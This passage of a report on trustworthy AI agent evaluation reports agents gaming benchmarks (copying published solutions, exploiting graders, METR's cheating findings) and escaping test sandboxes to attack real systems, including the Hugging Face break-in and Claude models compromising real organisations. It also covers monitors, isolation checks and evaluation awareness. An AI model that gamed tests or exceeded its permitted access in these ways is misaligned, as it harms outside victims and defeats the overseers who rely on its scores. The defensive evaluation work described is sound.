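Shao and colleagues sort exposures into five kinds, each with its own fix. If the answer is public, the evaluator needs to hide where the task came from or write a new task. If the agent can read hidden files, the evaluator needs to move them to a separate environment. Predictable tasks need more variation, and feedback that reveals the target needs limits. If the scoring procedure is faulty, the evaluator needs to check that the submission is valid and start each trial from a clean state.

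### What the HackDetect audit found

One of the two highest rates in the audit of 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks was on Frontier Science, OpenAI's test of scientific research tasks. There, 331 of 494 traces (67.0%) had misleading scores, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the task and copied its solution. All 494 traces were successful runs, out of 960 attempts, so the misleading ones make up about a third of all attempts.

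On AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, 66.7% of tasks (24 of 36) contained an exposure. This figure isn't a rate of cheating, because the agents didn't always use the exposure. In one task, the agent could have read the expected results but wrote a working program instead.

Neither rate describes benchmarks in general. No other group of traces exceeded 21.7%, and five groups had no positive cases. For five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the researchers audited only traces that already looked suspicious, so even these lower rates may be too high for the benchmark as a whole. The judging model's settings and the rules for reviewing its verdicts also varied between batches.

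The judge was GPT-5.5, which had also produced 283 of the successful Frontier Science runs. On 53 Frontier Science traces labelled by people, it found 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of the other 15 runs. Applying the correction formula to these counts would raise the 67.0% to about 85%, with an interval from roughly 65% to 100%. If the 53 traces are typical, the audit probably missed more cases than it wrongly reported.

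Shao and colleagues could calculate the gap in only five cases, where scores run from 0 to 1:

| Cause of the misleading score | Origin of the case | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks for an empty submission | Audited trace from WildClawBench | 1.00 |
| Fault in the scoring procedure | Report by the makers of EdgeBench | 0.859 |
| Feedback that revealed the target | Report by the makers of EdgeBench | 0.835 |
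| Predictable task generation | Test case built by the researchers | 0.621 |
| Published solution | Frontier Science traces | 0.447 |

These cases show that a shortcut can account for most of a score. They don't show the average effect, because the researchers built one of them and took two from another team's list of failures. In the Frontier Science case, traces that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the shortcut may not explain the whole gap.

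### Failing, discarding or accepting runs that cheat

Once an audit finds such a run, the evaluator has to decide how to count it. Suppose the refund agent passes 430 of its 600 trials properly, fails 110, and passes 60 by using a forbidden shortcut. Its success rate is 72% if the retailer counts the 60 as failures, 80% if it excludes them from the total, and 82% if it counts them as passes.

Much larger differences appeared when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was estimating Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

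| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Either of the other two rules would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions.

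Failing the shortcut trials gives the lowest possible estimate of the honest success rate, and accepting them gives the highest. The refund agent might have handled none of the 60 requests without the shortcut, or all of them, so its honest rate is between 72% and 82%. Discarding the trials assumes that they were no harder than the rest. If the agent takes shortcuts mainly when it is stuck, discarding removes hard tasks and raises the score. In Sol's case, discarding left METR with no data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

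The right scoring rule depends on the claim the result is meant to support. The retailer should count the 60 trials as failures, because an agent that gets around the rules isn't ready to handle money. A public body measuring the most a model can do should be more careful, since failing every such run can hide real ability. But counting them as successes gives credit for a different skill, because exploiting a fault in the test of a week-long project doesn't show that the agent could complete the project. If the evaluator has the resources, the best answer is to fix the fault and rerun the affected tasks, though the agent may find another one.

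All three calculations also depend on detecting shortcuts correctly. A shortcut that nobody notices counts as a success under every rule, and wrongly flagging an honest success turns it into a failure or removes it from the results. METR says that the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. The evaluator should therefore tell the agent what it may not do, choose the counting rule before the test, and also publish the result under the other two rules.

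### Separating the agent, the scoring and the audit

Preventing shortcuts is better than arguing about them afterwards. *Automating ML for Science* began with a pilot in which agents tried to improve published scientific models, using the original code and data. On 5 of 12 tasks, the agents gamed the evaluation severely. They reported results only from favourable parts of the test, used test data to make choices, changed the metric, or wrote the final answers directly into the output.

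The researchers then built AGENT4SCI, which divides the work among three agents:

1. The agent under test improves the model using training and validation data, and submits its code and trained models. It never has access to the test data.
2. An evaluation agent runs the submission on the held-out test data, using a standard scoring script.
3. An auditing agent reads the logs of both and compares suspicious passages with the submitted code.

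The agent and the grader run in separate containers that share no files, and only the grader's container holds the test data. So an agent can't change its score by editing its own copy of the scoring script.

The auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged none of the main runs. Because it is from the same family as two of the four agents under test, the researchers had auditors from three developers recheck 40 runs. All 120 verdicts were "clean". All three auditors also caught the five known cases from the pilot, and people agreed with the verdicts on 15 clean runs.

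The separation probably helped, but the researchers had also repaired the data splits and written missing scripts, so the improvement over the pilot may have several causes. The 120 matching verdicts are weaker evidence for the auditors than they seem, because auditors can agree when they all overlook the same thing. The auditors caught all five known cases, but an auditor that misses 45% of cheating would still do so about 5% of the time. Those cases were also severe, so catching them is little evidence that the auditors would catch subtle ones.

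A small retailer can use the same arrangement without three agents. The refund agent's container holds no answer key and no grading code. After each trial, the harness copies the final state to a separate machine, where the graders run. Someone who didn't build the agent then reads some of the traces.

Reading traces also reveals unearned scores that involve no cheating. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who saw a large improvement in a newer model and was about to report it to the company's researchers. The traces showed that the model had started limiting how many rows its database queries returned, a reasonable practice that happened to avoid a fault in the harness. After he fixed the fault, much of the improvement disappeared.

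The retailer can't read all 600 traces, but it can draw 60 at random from the passing trials, each for a different request. If a careful reader finds no shortcuts in them, the retailer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its passes involve a shortcut such a reader would notice. It should also read passes that look odd, such as very short trials or trials on requests that every other agent failed, but leave them out of the 5% estimate because it didn't choose them at random.

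## Keeping a test from reaching real systems

Moving the answer key to a separate machine protects the refund test only if the agent can't get the answers elsewhere, and it doesn't protect people outside the test. If someone building the environment copies the retailer's settings and forgets to replace the live payment account with the dummy one, each trial about the cracked kettle pays a real $64 to the customer who wrote the original complaint.

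Isolation, meaning the barriers between the test environment and everything else, protects third parties. It also keeps the protocol valid, because an agent that gets out may find what the evaluator withheld. In July 2026, the isolation in one of OpenAI's tests failed to do either.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI set up a test of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent exploits a software flaw to retrieve a secret called a flag. It left off the safeguards it gives to released products so that it could measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) had already disclosed in July that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. A research model that OpenAI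 never planned to release was responsible for most of the activity.

The environment had no direct internet access. It could reach one internal service, which supplied software packages, and OpenAI assumed that the agents could get no further. But that service had its own internet connection and didn't stop the agents from going further, even though OpenAI had tested the sandbox (the isolated computer in which an agent works).

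Most of the agents had already obtained their flags by cheating. They continued because they wrongly inferred that the grader also checked whether they had used the intended method. The break-in therefore gained them nothing, but a grader that checked only the flag would presumably have given them credit despite the cheating.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. Staff rebuilt the package service and evaluations resumed, but by 8 July agents were back on the internet. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging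 Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI failed to act on several early signs. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July, so most of what is known about how the May warning was handled comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI has since strengthened its sandboxes and now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in every tool-using evaluation of a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had already used such monitoring in much of its training, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since it was made after studying the incident.

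### Environments built by a contractor

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, built the environments.

The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. Neither of the two companies knew this, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between them. Unlike OpenAI's models, Anthropic's didn't need an unknown flaw to get out, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) points out. In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and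 the agent reached several hundred rows of that company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July and notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months and doubts that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

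The delay was longer than it first appeared. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in another environment from the same contractor. The first search had missed it, and Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

In the assessment, Anthropic also withdraws part of its July explanation, which was that Claude falsely believed the targets were simulated. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original run, with stronger evidence that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now also blames biased reasoning and recklessness, but it still believes that working isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

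Google and Meta have also had incidents in tests run by Irregular. The causes may have differed, but a contractor that works for several developers can repeat the same mistake in all their tests.

### A test with internet access by design

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave its agents internet access in a cybersecurity test. According to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

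The test relied on agents keeping to the exercise, so no technical barrier failed. The 8% rate applies to agents with some safeguards switched off, so it is not a failure rate for released products. The model was again Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default.

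### A procedure for containing a test

The evaluator starts by writing down what the agent may reach and do. The retailer's run record already lists the services the refund agent may contact, and the evaluator adds that the agent may write only to the simulated customer. The agent also needs to see these limits. Anthropic advises phrasing them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), because if a claim turns out to be false, the agent has no instruction to follow. When Anthropic reran parts of an incident with clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Written limits still can't replace technical ones, as Mythos 5's persistence shows.

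Next, the evaluator replaces live services with simulated ones. OpenAI's experience suggests checking which other systems each permitted service can reach. A fixed local copy of the software packages, with no outside connection, would replace a live package service and keep the versions constant. Fictional companies should have web addresses ending in ".test", which no real site can use.

The evaluator then checks the isolation before every run. Reading the settings isn't enough, since two companies were wrong about Irregular's environments. A simple check is to send a request from inside the environment to a harmless outside server that the evaluator controls. The request should fail, and the server's log should be empty. For cyber tests, Anthropic also asks partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. The partners run this test without internet access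 and under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the environment is secure, as OpenAI found.

Checking that tasks are solvable also helps contain the agent. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. Agents given a very large amount of reasoning did most of the damage, so impossible tasks weren't the only cause. Evaluators who want very hard tasks can let the agent end a trial by reporting that it found no permitted solution.

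A monitor needs to be able to stop a trial while it is running. Anthropic built one that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitor shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic tested a monitor that read the models' reasoning after the fact, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Monitoring network traffic avoids this problem. In the refund test, any attempt to contact an address that isn't on the list can end the trial, which then counts as a failure.

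If the retailer hires a contractor to build the environment, each duty needs a named person. This is one possible division:

| Duty | Responsible | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Write the boundary | Retailer's customer-service manager | Contractor's engineer confirms that the environment can enforce it |
| Configure the network | Contractor's engineer | Retailer's engineer reviews every permitted connection |
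| Check isolation before each run | Contractor's engineer | Retailer's engineer repeats the check independently |
| Watch the run | Contractor's duty officer | Retailer's duty officer; either can stop it alone |
| Approve a restart | Retailer's security manager | Contractor's engineer shows that the repair works |
| Notify those affected | Retailer's security manager | Contractor supplies traces and network logs |

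The second check must be independent. If the retailer's engineer only reads the contractor's report, both can make the same mistake.

When an agent does reach someone else's systems, the evaluator should stop the run, save the evidence and tell those affected what the agent accessed and when. It shouldn't wait for a full explanation. Anthropic's first explanation was partly wrong, but its notice still let two organisations begin repairs.

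### The NIST, NSA and CISA practices

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because of an executive order on official language that ExecutiveGov describes.

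Its central term is the "SI control incident", which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or means of oversight. "Uninstructed" excludes actions directed by an adversary. A large unauthorised payment by the refund agent would therefore not count if a customer had tricked the agent with instructions hidden in a message, but it probably would if there had been no such trick. The definition includes implicit limits, so it would probably cover the Anthropic incidents, in which the prompts never stated which systems were out of bounds.

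The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and include most of the steps above. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists a strict allowlist of network addresses, a monitored gateway for permitted traffic, and canaries, which are decoys placed where only an agent outside its limits would touch them. The agencies also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes.

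The agencies' advice on recovery is more demanding than the procedure above. They advise operators to rebuild from verified copies, test every control, and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. A replay alone might not have helped OpenAI in July, since its agents found new ways out after the rebuild. The agencies' advice to design controls on the assumption that agents will often find misconfigurations and vulnerabilities fits that case better.

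Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. He is an executive at a security company and has a commercial interest in the subject. The agencies do ask operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who weren't its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. But compliance is voluntary, and Anthropic's case shows how much victims can depend on the operator to tell them. Any existing legal duty to report still applies.

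Eurasia Review describes a different gap, the lack of a common international record of incidents and near misses. It proposes that each entry include the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. If one evaluator left a connection open, others could then learn from the record and avoid the same mistake.

Contracts may help enforce the practices. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and advises companies to check what their vendor contracts require on notification and cooperation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop also called for stronger contract terms on vendors' duties. However, the practices are in tension with privacy rules, because operators are expected to preserve detailed logs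 that other policies may require them to delete.

### What a closed environment costs

A closed environment is safer than one with internet access, and its contents don't change between trials. But it is less like deployment, where websites change, services fail and strangers reply. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. When a test of a pre-release model needs internet access, Anthropic now works out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its permitted scope.

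Options in between include saved copies of websites and a gateway that lets the agent read pages but not send anything. The gateway reduces the risk to others, but the agent could still look up answers, as agents did on Frontier Science when they found the papers the tasks were based on.

Very realistic simulations carry their own risk because they make it harder for an agent to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 took genuine security certificates, and even the year 2026 on the systems' clocks, as evidence that it was in a simulation.

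Testing a model with reduced safeguards involves a similar trade-off. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual scaffold and system prompt could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Testing without them gives a better estimate of what the model can do, but it requires much stronger isolation and is less useful for predicting how the product will behave.

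Isolating the refund agent makes the test only slightly less realistic, because the retailer can program the dummy payment service to time out or reject an account as often as the real one does.

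## Carrying a result over to a particular deployment

The retailer can make its test resemble its own shop, but another shop that buys the same agent can't assume it will get the same result. Suppose the retailer sells kitchenware, and a clothes shop also wants an agent to handle refunds of up to $100. The two shops differ in several ways:

| | Kitchenware shop | Clothes shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | One order database | Separate databases for online and in-store orders |
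| Permissions | Refunds only | Refunds and gift cards |
| Data | Records of returned parcels are current | Records run up to a day late |
| Policy | Goods must be unopened or faulty | Clothes must be "unworn" |
| Customers | Mostly write full messages | Many write a few words at a time |
| Human checks | Staff review each day's payouts | Nobody reviews payouts at weekends |
| Average wrong payout | $40 | $90 |

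Any of these differences could turn a pass into a failure. For instance, if a returned parcel is recorded a day late, the agent may refuse a refund that the customer is owed. Errors can also cost more even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 2% of requests that don't qualify for a refund. If 150 of every 1,000 requests at the kitchenware shop don't qualify, the shop loses $120 on three wrong payouts. If 300 of every 1,000 don't qualify at the clothes shop, it loses $540 on six.

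### Reweighting by the mix of requests

The mix of requests is the easiest difference to correct for. The clothes shop can take the agent's success rate on each kind of request from the kitchenware shop's test and average the rates using its own mix:

expected success = Σ w(k) × s(k)

Here w(k) is the share of the shop's requests that are of kind k, and s(k) is the agent's success rate on that kind. With invented figures:

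| Kind of request | Tasks in the test | Success rate | Share at kitchenware shop | Share at clothes shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged or faulty item | 60 | 98% | 50% | 15% |
| Change of mind | 36 | 90% | 30% | 35% |
| Split delivery or gift | 6 | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| Doesn't qualify | 18 | 80% | 15% | 30% |

Expected success is 91% at the kitchenware shop and 82% at the clothes shop. With a threshold of 90%, the agent passes at one and fails at the other, although it handles each kind of request equally well at both. (A refusal for the wrong reason also counts as a failure, so few of the failures in the last row are wrong payouts.)

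The second figure is much less certain because split deliveries and gifts make up a fifth of the clothes shop's requests, but the test contained only six of them. The standard error could be as large as 5.2 percentage points for the clothes shop, compared with 2.5 for the kitchenware shop. If the clothes shop drew 120 test requests from its own mailbox instead, the standard error would be at most about 3.3 points. Reweighting is an easy way to decide whether an agent is worth testing on a shop's own requests, but it shouldn't replace that test.

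### What reweighting cannot repair

If the test left out a kind of request, the formula has no success rate for it. If 10% of the clothes shop's requests concern gift cards, which the kitchenware shop doesn't issue, and the other 90% follow the mix above, overall success could be anywhere from 74% to 84%. Generalised accuracy doesn't solve this, because it covers only requests the kitchenware shop might have received.

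The formula also assumes that the agent is equally good at a given kind of request in both shops, which can be false when a policy is vague. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) paired 40 return tasks, built around ambiguities in Amazon's return policy such as what counts as "unused", with ten simulated customers each, and ran four models on all 400 combinations. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of cases, and in 13.3% each reached a different one. The researchers chose the tasks for their ambiguity, so these rates don't apply to ordinary refunds. Outcomes also varied when the same model repeated a case. Two runs of GPT-4.1 agreed 69.5% of the time, and two runs of GPT-OSS-120B agreed 28.6% of the time.

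People also disagreed about which outcomes were acceptable, so a better model may not solve the problem. The clothes shop has to decide what "unworn" means. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave the agents a definite rule for each ambiguity, policy adherence rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. The tone a shop asks for may matter too, since agents told to be "direct" refused more refunds than agents told to be "very helpful".

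An agent's success rate can change when its tools are replaced by others that do the same job. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), average success fell from 97.9% under normal conditions to 49.1% when the tools and their output were heavily altered. Success was still 93.0% when tools were only renamed, but 14.2% when part of a tool's output was missing. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports a different pattern for the model Hunyuan-3-High, whose score fell most when a tool's description was replaced, and only about five points when a fake tool was added or a real one removed. The two benchmarks changed descriptions in different ways, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but a shop can't tell in advance which difference will matter for its agent.

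Agents that work through a screen can be even more sensitive. In *OpenApps* (2025), the success rate of one model, Kimi-VL, ranged from 4% to 63% across versions of the same apps. Repeating the test on only one version would have missed most of that variation.

### Simulated customers and real ones

An agent's test score can change considerably depending on which model plays the customer. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On 114 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 58.8% to 88.6% across seven simulated customers. Each task had only one trial per customer, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap of about 30 points.

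Some of the successes were also easier than intended. In 24.4% of the successful trials, the simulated customer broke its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. The agent made about one fewer tool call on average in these trials. A final-state check can't detect the customer's deviation because the refund is still correct.

Changing the model that simulates the customer doesn't always affect how agents behave. When *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in that role, seven service agents behaved in broadly the same way. Both are capable models, though, and may play a customer similarly.

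*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people by having 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models tested as customers than it did with people. People wrote more short messages, were less polite and gave less information at once. They were paid to play a role, so real customers with their own money at stake may differ further from simulated ones.

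An average can also hide differences between groups of customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people use a GPT-4o agent for 18 retail tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ significantly from one another or from those of US participants of the same age.

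The clothes shop can't correct for all this by subtracting a fixed number of points from a simulated score. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026), customers who wandered off topic lowered GPT-5.4's success by 14.2 points in telecom but raised it by 6.2 in retail. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. If the agents rank differently in the tests with people, the shop shouldn't use the simulated scores to choose between them.

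### From passing tests to usable work

Even when a test has the right tasks and customers, work that passes may not be ready to use. The clearest evidence comes from programming, where a project's maintainers decide whether to merge a patch (accept a proposed change into the code).

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small study of 18 tasks from two open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project's tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the true merge rate for passing patches could still be as high as about 53%. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had faults in documentation or formatting. The reviewers estimated that repairing them would take an average of 26 minutes each. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours per task,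 so a patch that wasn't ready to merge could still have saved time.

In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those.

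To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. The adjusted merge rates were about 24 points lower than test scores on average, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. If the true figure were 55%, near the lower end of its 95% interval, the adjusted gap would still be about 16 points.

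So the test pass rate overstated how much of the work was ready to merge. The models may have been capable of better work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap may differ for current models. METR also found that merge rates improved more slowly than test scores, but that result depends on which models are included.

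Customer service has a similar gap, but in both directions. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failed as successful. They rated 33% of those it marked as passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgment can be wrong, since a customer may be pleased with a refund the policy forbids, and earlier audits found wrong answer keys in τ-bench. User reports are a useful check on a grader but can't replace it.

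Whether an agent's work is usable also depends on who handles it next. Good drafts are enough for a shop whose staff review every decision, but a shop that lets the agent make payments unsupervised needs finished work. Both can record how many minutes staff spend correcting each case, which a pass rate doesn't measure.

### When a model recognises the test

All these comparisons assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. If this happens in some trials, the rate of wrong payouts in the test is a mixture:

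test rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Here r is the share of trials in which the model recognises the test, a is its error rate in those trials, and b is its error rate in the others. If the model never mistakes a real customer for a test, its error rate in the shop will be b. If the model made wrong payouts in 1% of all trials, but recognised 80% of the trials as tests and made no wrong payouts in those, then b is 5%. If it recognised every trial, the test could not be used to estimate b.

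A model may also behave worse when it believes its environment is simulated. In the incidents described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while treating them as simulated. Without other evidence, an evaluator therefore can't tell whether a test makes the model look better or worse than it would be in deployment.

The clothes shop can remove obvious clues, such as customers called "Test User" or orders that all have the same date. Long, polite messages from simulated customers might also give a test away. The shop can then tell the agent in half the trials, chosen at random, that this is a test. A change in behaviour would show that the agent responds to that information. No change would be weaker evidence that it doesn't behave differently when tested, because it might have recognised the other trials as tests as well. Searching the traces for remarks about being tested can help,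 but the agent may recognise a test without writing that down.

The best evidence comes from comparing test results with results from real use on the same kinds of request. A difference might still arise because customers behave differently, not because the model recognises the test.

### From test to full release

Tabassi and colleagues report that workshop participants considered field testing necessary, such as controlled pilots or monitored trials with real users, followed by continued monitoring. They also want research on predictive validity, meaning how well a test forecasts performance in use. An addendum to the Australian Government's AI technical standard already requires agencies to test agents against unexpected inputs. Agencies must also check that agents choose the right tools, pass them accurate values and retrieve stored information correctly.

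Neither document sets out a detailed release plan, but the clothes shop could start by listing the differences from the earlier test, as in the table at the start of this section, and marking those that could change a decision or its cost.

It then selects perhaps 40 of the kitchenware shop's test tasks that have the same correct answer under both policies. It runs them twice, first in the kitchenware shop's environment and then in its own. If the first run doesn't reproduce the earlier result, something in the configuration has changed. If only the second run does worse, the cause probably lies in the clothes shop's tools, data or instructions.

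The clothes shop next runs local tasks drawn from its mailbox, including some about gift cards and late records. People play the customer in some of these tasks. The shop reports the local results separately from the core results, because in a combined score, good results on familiar tasks could hide poor results on new ones.

The agent then takes on real requests in stages. These figures are only examples:

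| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | Drafts decisions on copies of 500 requests while staff handle the real ones | At least 90% correct; no payout proposed on a request that doesn't qualify |
| Approval | Talks to customers, but staff approve every payout | Staff correct fewer than 10% of cases over four weeks |
| Limited release | Handles 5% of requests alone, with payouts up to $25 | Reviewed cases meet the same standards as in the test |
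| Full release | Handles all requests up to $100 | Continued sampling |

In the parallel run, staff decide without seeing the agent's draft, and a third person settles any disagreement without knowing which decision was the agent's. Staff decisions alone aren't a fully reliable standard, just as METR's maintainers rejected patches that their projects had already merged. About 150 of the 500 requests won't qualify for a refund, which is enough to rule out a wrong-payout rate above 2% if the agent pays none of them. An agent with a true rate of 1% would fail this test about 78% of the time, so a shop that can manage a longer run should plan one that allows a few errors.

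A parallel run tests an agent's decisions better than its conversations, because the customer is replying to a member of staff, not the agent. The approval stage does test the conversations, but staff may start approving proposals without reading them. The shop can check for this by inserting a few proposals it knows are wrong, while blocking the actual payments.

During the limited release, the software should randomly choose the 5% of requests that go to the agent, because staff might pick the easy ones. The shop also decides beforehand which events, such as a payment to the wrong person, will send the agent back a stage.

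After the full release, staff read a random sample of live traces every week. A sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of including a fault that affects 1% of requests, so complaints and unusually large payouts deserve a separate review.

### Changes that void a result

The Australian Government's addendum requires periodic re-validation but doesn't list the changes that should trigger it. A reasonable rule is that a result no longer supports a release after any change that could alter the agent's decisions or make its errors more harmful.

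| Change | What happens to the earlier result |
|---|---|
| New model, model version or numerical precision | Void; repeat the core and local tests |
| New scaffold or way of handling long conversations | Void; repeat the core and local tests |
| Higher payout limit or a new tool that can change records | Void for the release decision; test the new powers before granting them |
| New tool description, output format or system prompt | Void until the core and the affected local tasks pass again |
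| New refund policy | Void for affected requests; also rerun a sample of the others |
| New language or group of customers | Still valid for existing customers but doesn't cover the new ones |
| Removal of a human check | Success rate still valid, but the release decision is void |
| Different mix of requests | Reweight; add tasks of any kind that has become common |
| Fault in the grader or leaked answers | Void; regrade saved traces if the trials themselves were sound |

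Changes to tools are easy to overlook because the agent's own code stays the same. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) uses the term "interface drift" for changes to a tool's interface after deployment that don't alter what the tool does. If a supplier renames a field in the order database, the shop should treat the change as a reason to retest the agent, even if staff see no difference on their screens.

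El Filali and Bedar liken retesting an agent after a change to running unit tests on code. The change in score between versions matters more here than the score itself. The common core is convenient for this, but it is small. If results vary as much as in the earlier comparison of two refund agents, 40 tasks with five trials each will reliably detect only drops of about 9 points or more. Passing the core again is therefore enough for a minor change to a tool, but not for a new model.

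The shop should compare each new version with both the previous one and the one it originally approved. Otherwise, five updates could each lower success by two points, a drop too small to look serious, and leave the agent ten points worse.

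## What common standards specify and what they leave open

The clothes shop had to retest the agent partly because its business was different, but also because nothing obliged the kitchenware shop to run or report its test in a way that others could reuse. A common standard could help with that, but the word "standard" covers four different things:

- A *common interface* lets one program run many agents on many tests.
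- A *common record* puts every result in the same format.
- A *common procedure* tells evaluators how to run a test, for example how to choose the number of trials.
- A *common pass mark* states which score is good enough.

Common standards for evaluating agents are most developed for interfaces, where several open-source programs are in regular use. Common record formats exist but are voluntary, procedures are mostly drafts and guides, and there is no widely accepted pass mark. Two organizations could use the same program and file format and still get scores that can't be compared, because one allows ten turns per request and the other allows fifty. Even if they followed the same procedure, they could disagree about whether 90% is enough to pass.

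### What shared software does

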